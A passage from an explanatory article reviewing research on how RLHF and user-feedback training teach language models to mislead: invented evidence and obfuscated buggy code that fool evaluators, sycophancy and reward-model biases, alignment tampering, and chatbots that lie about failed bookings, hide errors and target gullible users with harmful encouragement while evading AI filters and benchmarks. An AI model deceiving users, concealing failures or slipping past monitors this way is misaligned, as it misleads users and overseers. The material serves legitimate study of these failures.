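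For question answering, the team trained one model against each of two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of argument, and a general one trained on visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the team imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 for any other. This rule agreed with human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as closely as people agreed with each other (0.63).

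The human evaluators were 35 experienced readers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, and ten students who could program in Python. The team had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. A passage was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

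| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, 23.5 with the general one and 18.3 in programming. The team calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers,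 more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Most evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, between 71% and 90% of them depending on the task and reward model. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the increase was not due to less effort. With only ten programmers, though, the comparison between individuals barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

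Evaluators' comments helped explain how the outputs fooled them. The question-answering model already invented evidence before RLHF, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, they were more convincing and included made-up statistics. The model also picked out passages of the story that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up trying to follow them and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

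None of these tactics requires an intention to mislead. In training, a program received full reward if only a hard test would reveal its bug, and no reward if an easy test exposed it. This rewarded concealing bugs from easy tests, which also worked on human evaluators because they write easy tests too. The tangled code came more from the lack of a penalty, since the reward never depended on whether anyone could read the program.

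To test whether the imperfect training reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than before. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It recognised bad code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the programs that had fooled the evaluators. A failed probe is weak evidence about what goes on inside a model, but it suggests that tools tested on deliberately planted deception may miss the kind that training produces by accident.

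### What the reanalysis found

The study mattered because it claimed that the misleading behaviour had emerged from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on it and began by rerunning the question-answering experiment with the original code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). As before, the reward went up and accuracy did not. But each of their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The original team's published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

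Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which cut off each story after a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Its judgement is probably a reasonable guide, since it chose the right answer from the full story in at least 92% of cases.

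The reward models had even less information, receiving the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the story. Neither the model nor its judge could usually identify the right answer, so training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions neither limitation. A table in the original paper's appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story. But the table also leaves the story out of the answering model's inputs, although that model saw part of it, so few readers would have spotted the problem from the table.

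They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both the answering model and the reward model the whole story, asked the answering model to reason before choosing, and replaced Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% afterwards, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer within the length limit, since accuracy dipped early in training, when more answers were incomplete.

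This is strong evidence that a model can learn to answer correctly when it and its judge have the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. But Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they don't know how often people would accept the repaired model's remaining wrong answers.

### Were the missing stories to blame?

Because the repair changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes some changes to isolate their effect. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected for a model that had not seen most of the story. But reward hacking, which they define as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy, did not return, because accuracy did not fall.

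Removing the information again did not bring back the original reward hacking, which complicates their explanation that the missing information was its only cause. The ablation shows that the large gain in accuracy required the full story. It also suggests that the original reward hacking depended on something else as well, perhaps the older model or its prompts, which they did not test separately.

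One possible reason is the quotation check described in their new prompts. A system compares every quotation with the story and labels it as verified or unverified, and the prompts instruct the reward model not to rely on unverified quotations. Invented quotations were among the original model's most effective tactics. If the check stayed in place during the ablation, it could have made this tactic less effective even though the reward model had no access to the story.

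The answer also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises without a matching improvement in correctness, which doesn't require accuracy to fall. In the ablation, the reward appears to have risen while accuracy stayed near chance, which could be the same pattern. Finding out would require people to judge the arguments from that run.

The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters do not have time to check a long text against every answer, and a reward model without the text imitates them. They also argued that popular training software routinely cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power of the leading laboratories and may still train this way.

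Studying hurried raters is realistic, but a reward model without access to the story is an extreme version of a hurried rater. The evaluators in the experiment could at least search the passage for three minutes, and before RLHF they did somewhat better than guessing. According to Wen and colleagues, the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. Hurry among raters also doesn't explain why the model answering the question was not given the story. The point about software may be true of some companies, but it makes the result a warning about a particular engineering mistake rather than about RLHF in general.

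### What still holds

The human measurements remain valid for the models that the evaluators saw. With the story in front of them, people accepted 65 to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, compared with 41 to 47% before training. But the explanation has changed. In most cases the model could not have known the right answer, so training taught it to bluff in front of a judge that could not check, rather than to hide something it knew. This is still a form of soft deception. Similar conditions exist outside the laboratory, for example when an assistant has no access to a hotel's booking system and the user, who has not yet travelled, cannot check what it says.

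The programming result has fewer known problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off for being too long, and the model could write no more than 384 tokens, a limit that Chandna and colleagues suggest may have favoured dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun this experiment. However, when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing every test, the model wrote more correct ones, so it had enough information to improve. The result is good evidence that training against a few easy tests produces bugs that people will miss if they also have only a few easy tests. A developer who uses the full set of tests should expect a much smaller effect.

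Neither experiment gives a reliable estimate of the effect in well-designed training, where the model has the information it needs and raters can check part of its work. Such a model may become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, looked for this pattern in Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, two small models with published versions from successive stages of training. They asked raters whether an answer was correct, first without the model's explanation and then with it, and compared the versions before and after preference training (direct preference optimization).

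Accuracy rose with preference training on all four question sets with detailed results, and wrong answers usually became harder to catch. The wrong answers were divided into those that raters had accepted without an explanation and those they had rejected, giving 16 before-and-after comparisons across the two models and four question sets. In 14 of these, raters who read the explanation caught a smaller share of errors after preference training. The largest drop for Tulu was on school arithmetic problems. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without an explanation, raters who read the explanation caught 71.7% before preference training and 60.2% after it.

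Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the errors. Part of the drop could instead occur because training corrects the easier mistakes first, and the remaining ones may be harder for anyone to spot. The raters were also AI models rather than people, though they agreed moderately well with 19 students in a check on 40 competition mathematics questions. The explanations did not help the students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without one and 80.9% with one.

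Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help the AI raters either. But notes from an outside fact-checker helped them on factual questions, much as quoted evidence had helped the people in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

Fewer errors can get past raters overall even when each error is harder to catch. On the arithmetic problems, preference training cut Tulu's wrong answers from 34.1% to 17.8%. If half of the wrong answers had fooled raters without an explanation, the share of all answers that were both wrong and undetected fell from about 7% to 5%, even though each remaining mistake was more likely to get past a rater.

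## What reward models learn from raters' preferences

During most of training, a reward model scores outputs in place of the raters, so its scores determine how training affects a fault that the raters overlook. The reward model may also fail to penalise the fault, or it may penalise it because of what it learned from other data. It may also reward the fault, even though the raters merely ignored it.

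### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which answer won, not why. Take the contract summaries again, and suppose that in every pair the one that omits the awkward clause is also easier to read. No rater notices the omission, and the readable summary wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. A simple reward model that adds up points for each feature then has only one equation to satisfy:

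points for readability + points for omitting the clause = 1.1

Any split of the 1.1 points between readability and the omission fits the data, including one that gives them all to readability. Training that starts both values at zero and adjusts them equally will end with 0.55 points each. An omission then earns 0.55 points even in a summary that is no easier to read, enough to win 63% of comparisons with an otherwise identical summary that includes the clause. The reward model therefore favours an omission to which the raters were indifferent. Readable summaries that kept the clause would have allowed training to separate the two effects, but the data contained none.

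*Reward Blindness* (2026), a paper on models that turn questions into database queries, proves that if outputs with an error earn the same average reward as outputs without it, reinforcement learning has no systematic tendency to make the error rarer or more common. The error's frequency can still change by chance, or because the error tends to occur with something that does earn reward.

Predicting raters' choices more accurately does not solve this. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic. None reached 0.74 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple features, such as the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84, but a model that predicts raters' choices better also reproduces more of their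 errors.

### Alignment tampering

The model being trained usually writes the answers that raters compare, so its habits determine which faults and merits appear together. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* that a model can shape the preference data this way and cause RLHF to strengthen an unwanted behaviour. The model doesn't need to know that it is in training for this to happen.

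The researchers deliberately created such a case. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse one that didn't, about equally often. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.2% of pairs, only the best answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the worst did. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

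Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. This reversal happened because the word nearly always came with the better answer in the training pairs.

The table shows how often answers contained the word before and after optimisation. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and "best of 16" means generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

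| Set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or direct preference optimization | 19.4% | about 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, without the trigger phrase | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Best of 16, answers with "AI" only slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| PPO on an ordinary Qwen3-4B, with the biased reward model | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| PPO on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, with the biased reward model | 11.0% | 15.0% |

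When answers with and without the keyword were equally good, best-of-16 selection did not make the keyword more common. The effect therefore depends on a link between the fault and quality, though a weak link is enough. Hahm and colleagues also tested nine other biases in place of the keyword, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a drive for self-preservation, and best-of-16 selection amplified all of them.

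A better reward model would not necessarily have helped. Four outside reward models preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, but among the doctored model's answers they still picked more with "AI", because those answers were better. The last two rows of the table are closer to normal training, since the researchers had not built the link into these models. The biased reward model alone caused the increases there, and they were much smaller. In another test, it took only 5% biased pairs in the preference data for the bias to grow.

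Of three reward models designed to resist such exploitation, two kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the models trained with them beat the original model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. The model trained with the third won more than 90% of comparisons, but the word reached 100% of its answers. Collecting new comparisons and retraining had suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly.

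Hahm and colleagues leave open whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training. Raters could also see the keyword in their experiment, which shows that even a visible fault can spread if it comes with a merit that matters more to raters. A hidden fault should spread more easily, because raters would not penalise it and the reward model would then learn to reward it.

### Agreement with the user and unjustified confidence

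Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-studied fault of this kind. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters tended to favour answers matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this preference makes a trained model more sycophantic. Under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under stronger optimisation, the result depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

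An example with invented numbers shows why this favours subtle faults. Suppose half of a model's answers to mistaken users agree with them. Nine in ten of these agree subtly and beat a correction 60% of the time. The rest agree blatantly and lose 99% of the time, which pulls the average score of agreeing answers 0.09 points below that of corrections. But if training maximises reward with the drift penalty from the earlier contract example set at β = 1, blatant agreement almost disappears and subtle agreement grows by more than enough to replace it, so agreement rises from 50% to 57% of answers.

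Shapira and colleagues took many prompts in which the user suggested something false, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the remaining majority. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the false claim.

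Inability to identify the correct answer does not fully explain the exceptions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models only on questions where each had given the correct answer its highest score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer in 24 to 63% of cases. An older model had the highest rate, but a newer one reached 58%.

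All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When researchers added such hedges to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hosking and colleagues found a similar preference for assertive answers in crowdworkers. Explicit labels can have a similar effect. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model ranked the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence above a wrong one. The ranking reversed when researchers added a warning to the correct answer and labelled the wrong one "helpful and safe".

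Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging by finding the pattern of internal activity that separates hedged from blunt answers and subtracting it. The same method failed for sycophancy because it also weakened the reward models' support for users who were right. Some newer reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them favouring long answers, overcorrected and preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several misleading cues at once, so removing one redirects optimisation towards the others. Such a shift would count as displacement even if no monitor penalised the model's behaviour.

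An AI judge's choices can favour sycophancy even when the judge is told to avoid it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemma model to compare answers using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the reward model scored answers on named criteria, the researchers could see this weight and replace it with a penalty, which made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions. This remedy works only for faults that someone has anticipated and included in the criteria.

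### Omissions, vague replies and harmful advice

AI judges are much better at noticing what is wrong in a text than what is missing from it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared eight ways of using AI to check clinical notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when a note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out. Under the best design, they did slightly better on critical omissions (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57). Whether the note still mentioned the fact made a bigger difference. The judges scored 0.69 when a fact had disappeared completely, but 0.53 when the note had originally stated it twice and one mention remained.

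In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), AI reviewers checked answer keys for vocabulary questions. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of planted wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of planted omissions. The largest found 37.5% of the omissions, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions per correct key. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore still leave many omissions undetected.

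In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people reacted to replies to potentially harmful requests. Some replies appeared cooperative but gave only general information, without stating that the rest was withheld. These vague replies drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals, but six reward models rated them less favourably than users did. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a defect in the reward models, since vague replies can keep people safe without annoying them. But a refusal disguised as help can also mislead, and training on these reward models would encourage it less than training on users' reactions would.

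Reward models can also reliably reject subtle harm, at least when a sound answer is available for comparison. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) paired sound advice with plausible but harmful advice on medicine, money, law and five other subjects, matching the answers for length and hedging. Two leading reward models, both from the Skywork family, preferred the harmful advice in none of the 799 pairs.

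This ability is easy to weaken. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained one of the reward models further on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labelling the politer answer in each pair as better. The model then preferred the harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. Training it to favour politeness had greatly narrowed the gap between its scores for sound and harmful advice.

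### How a harmful preference spreads

The study's main experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harm produces harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Puri and Prakash again used 1,000 pairs from one subject, either medicine or finance, but now labelled the harmful answer as better. The Llama-based reward model then preferred harmful advice in 86% of pairs on the other seven subjects after medical training, and in 97% after financial training. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for, it preferred the harmful answer less often, in 17% and 37% of pairs respectively.

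The experiment shows how a bad preference can spread, but not how raters come to have one, because the researchers created the preference by reversing every label. In ordinary data, mistaken choices about medical advice would be mixed with many correct ones, which should limit how far the mistakes generalise. The experiment does suggest that raters' mistakes in one field could affect other fields if they were consistent enough.

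### What benchmark accuracy can reveal

Developers compare reward models on benchmarks, which measure how often a model prefers the answer that labellers marked as best. If labellers overlooked a fault in 50 of 1,000 pairs and so marked the worse answer as better, a reward model that made the same mistakes could score 100%, while one that ranked every pair correctly would score 95%.

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also differ greatly in what they favour. RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark, covers factuality, mathematics and safety among other things. Puri and Prakash's harmful training lowered the Llama-based reward model's overall score by only 4.8 to 5.3 points, and it still outscored the unmodified Qwen-based one. Scores on the safety part fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points. When Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedged answers, average accuracy on the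 benchmark stayed at 70.1%, so the score had not reflected the bias.

An average across different qualities can also hide a poor result on one of them. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to read six qualities from reward models' internal activity. For two of the reward models, the classifiers' average accuracy was 74.4%, but their accuracy at telling harmful from harmless answers was only 54.5%. Surface cues can inflate benchmark scores. *UNMASK* (2026) found that an apologetic refusal was a near-perfect sign of the right answer in RewardBench 2's safety questions, and that headings helped to predict the right answer in its factual questions. The analysis did not test whether any reward model relies on these cues.

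Stronger AI models can find some of what labellers missed. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions and looked for questions where more capable models were *less* likely to agree with the official answer. They flagged 5% of the questions they analysed, and 32% of those in one set of difficult chat comparisons. In one flagged question, the official answer stated that Japanese custom expects women to take the lead in business meetings. GPT-5.4, reviewing the official answers with the help of other strong models' judgements, rated 81% of the flagged ones wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out barely changed which questions ranked as most suspicious.

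Most reward models showed no special tendency to agree with the bad labels, but the Llama-based Skywork model did. It leads the RewardBench 2 rankings and had rejected all of Puri and Prakash's harmful advice. On preference questions, it agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they could not check. Their method depends on capable models disagreeing with the labels, so it cannot find faults that those models also miss.

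AI judges can also search for faults that a reward model is rewarding. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), one judge examines high-scoring replies for recurring faults and adds a penalty for each new one it finds. A second judge then applies the penalties. It sees only one reply at a time and the surrounding conversation, so it could catch flattery or padding but not a pattern across many outputs, such as price collusion.

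## Training on users' ratings

Most of the raters discussed so far had no stake in the answers they judged, but users do. Companies have good reasons to train on users' reactions, which are free, arrive continuously and track how much people like the product. The most detailed experiment on such training used simulated users. The best-known real case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

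### Simulated thumbs up and down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another AI model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per environment and treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then retrained the chatbot on both using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The retrained chatbot produced the conversations for the next round, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

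Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for the conversations, which fell into four environments.

| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user struggling with gambling, theft or violence, for example, wants encouragement to carry on | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | A user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking system fails | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
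| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that far more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well, apart from some bad advice in the third environment and a good deal of agreement with users' political views in the fourth. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In the most dangerous therapy scenarios, every reply was eventually harmful. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised replacing exactly what was sold so that nobody would notice. Training also made three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and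 27 billion parameters, much more harmful.

Every user in these first runs rewarded harmful replies, so a shift towards harmful behaviour is no surprise. The speed of the shift is more informative, because a few rounds were enough to overcome the model's safety training even though KTO has no special way of searching for new behaviour and relies on whatever replies the model happens to produce.

### A booking system that always fails

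The booking-assistance environment bears most directly on visibility. A user might ask for three tickets to *Hamilton* in New York. The assistant queries the booking system, which returns an error in every conversation. The user sees only the assistant's next message, not the query or the error.

Training produced three kinds of reply. In some, the assistant lied and said the booking had gone through. In others, it cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the rest, it acted as if it had never tried to make the booking and asked for more details. Only the first kind is a plain lie. The other two contain nothing that a booking record would contradict, but they still leave the user with a false picture of what happened.

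This is a clear case of rewarded concealment, because admitting the error lowered the rating and hiding it did not. But Williams and colleagues wrote the user's preference into the experiment by including the sentence "The user doesn't like errors" in the simulated user's instructions. Real users also dislike errors, but some would give a thumbs up to an assistant that admitted one and suggested what to do next.

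The assistant's instructions also stated that users could not see error messages and would learn of a failure only if the assistant told them. The instructions prohibited giving any ticket details that had not come from a successful query, so an invented confirmation broke an explicit rule. Because the statement about visibility was the same in every conversation, the experiment can't show whether the assistant used it. The assistant may have estimated that nobody would find out, which would be detection-conditional behaviour, or it may just have repeated whatever earned high ratings. Training or testing the same assistant with users who do see the error would distinguish these explanations, but Williams and colleagues did not include such a condition.

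Two other results suggest that the habit of deception was broader than one specific tactic. When the researchers had the trained assistant write out its reasoning before replying, it stopped inventing bookings but still did not mention the error. In one example, it wrote in its reasoning, "Mentioning the error is not helpful". A chatbot trained only on action advice, where it had learned to leave out risks, consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to the booking environment.

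### How the chatbot came to target 2% of users

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to drink or steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in these conversations into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed the harmful behaviour, and the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it. The chatbot also received notes about each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

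Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with everyone else. An invented example shows why. Suppose a harmful reply gets 9 points from a gameable user and 2 from anyone else, while a sound reply gets 4 and 7 respectively. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, the harmful reply averages 2.1 points and the sound one 6.9, so training favours sound advice for everybody. The harmful reply scores better on average only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 50%. Starting from 2%, that requires a clue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The notes provided such a clue, since the two groups had different character traits.

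The clue does not have to relate to vulnerability. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described gullible people, possibly because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. In another version, the two groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to work out which users were gameable during the conversation. It made many mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

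Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

Targeting also makes the harm harder to find. If the chatbot misbehaves with every gameable user and nobody else, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

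Reading the chatbot's reasoning would be of limited help. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write down and question its motives before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely wrote openly of exploiting the user's dependence. Written reasoning also may not reflect what determines a model's answer.

### Safety data, AI filters and benchmarks

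The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This made little difference, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to screen conversations before training. They tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles and a five-point scale, each time discarding the conversations that failed. In a fourth version, they trained on the failed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

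In the booking environment, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini, the filter's judge, let many of these conversations through, although it had the failed query in its input and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to measure the steering, asking it specifically whether the assistant was trying to persuade the user not to book. The judge could therefore detect the behaviour when given a description of it, but often missed it when asked only whether anything was wrong.

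This fits displacement, and the experiment includes the comparison run needed to test for it. Users may also be worse off in one respect, because someone who has lost interest in the trip has no reason to suspect anything, whereas someone with a false confirmation will find out at the theatre.

In therapy talk and political questions, by contrast, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline cases that the filter let through. If slightly more encouraging replies are consistently rated higher among those that pass, training can keep making the chatbot more encouraging until it gives replies the filter would have removed.

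Standard benchmarks often failed to detect this behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained models. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained only with gameable users, and the scores of the model trained with 2% gameable users did not differ from the original model's. The benchmark questions come without notes about a gullible user, so they never trigger the behaviour. In therapy talk, safety training improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the training had worked.

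### The same scenarios under a different training method

How easily models learn such behaviour depends on more than the ratings. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the environments, leaving out the booking assistant, and trained 11 chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users in each environment were gameable. As before, notes identified these users in therapy talk. In the other two environments, the models had to infer which users were gameable from their writing, such as whether a message sought approval.

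Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model wrote five replies to each message and learned from the differences between their ratings. A separate judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. The main measure was the largest gap in these scores during training between replies to gameable users and replies to other users.

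The second column of the table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and this gap. A value of 1 would mean that larger models always exploited gameable users more, and −1 that they always exploited them less. The last two columns cover the ratings from gameable users, which are discussed below.

| Environment | Correlation with model size | Variation in ratings explained by harm score alone | Explained by harm score and wording |
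|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 | 5% | 24% |
| Action advice | +0.81 | 29% | 48% |
| Political questions | +0.72 | 65% | 70% |

Larger models were safer in therapy conversations and more exploitative in the other two settings. The political result is the least reliable, since leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation to 0.12.

To find out why larger models were more exploitative in action advice but safer in therapy talk, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. After they also added notes about vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style, larger models were safer here too. They suggest that larger models respond better to explicit warning signs, such as a therapist's role or a description of a vulnerable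 patient. Larger models are also better at noticing that someone wants approval, and where nothing calls for caution, training teaches them to use this skill to exploit users.

The protection in therapy talk came from safety training. Two seven-billion-parameter models that had not been trained as chat assistants became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The researchers made this comparison only in therapy talk, so the reversal across environments is a finding about model size. The suggestion that safety training helps in one setting and fails in another is an inference from that finding.

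The results may differ from the earlier ones because GRPO can build only on replies the model already produces fairly often. A harmful reply that a model gives 1% of the time has an 80% chance of appearing in a batch of 160 conversations, where KTO may select it as one of the ten best, but only a 5% chance of appearing among five replies to one message. Eshuijs and colleagues did not train the same models with both methods, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. Their runs were also short, at 600 user messages each. The Qwen model with four billion parameters showed no exploitation for the first half of its run, then showed more than the two smallest models, so a model that was still safe at the end of its run might have become unsafe with more training.

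Tests before training gave little warning of later exploitation. The three largest Qwen models all started with no gap, but their gaps differed widely after training. Of seven types of safety benchmark, only sycophancy scores clearly predicted exploitation, and only in action advice.

### What the simulated users paid for

Eshuijs and colleagues also analysed 15,636 replies to gameable users to see what had earned high ratings. On political questions, replies earned them mostly by agreeing with the user. In therapy conversations, how much a reply encouraged the harmful behaviour explained only 5% of the variation in ratings. This may be because the models wrote few very harmful replies there, and it does not show that the judge would have given such replies low ratings.

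Wording mattered more in the two advice environments. Ratings fell when the model used cautious phrases such as "before making" or "consequences", refused outright, or suggested seeing a doctor or therapist. They rose when it asked the user questions. A model could therefore please vulnerable users without encouraging anything harmful, which helps explain how the larger models received high ratings in therapy talk while staying comparatively safe.

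In therapy conversations, cautious phrases lowered users' ratings more than encouragement raised them, so leaving out a warning was an easy way to get higher ratings. For example, a user considering a glass of wine before work could get a warm, curious reply that never mentions the risk. The reply would score low for encouragement, but raters would seldom notice the missing warning.

On political questions, words such as "however" raised the rating, even though gameable users wanted agreement. Many replies mentioned the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right, so an observer looking for signs of balance would have found them.

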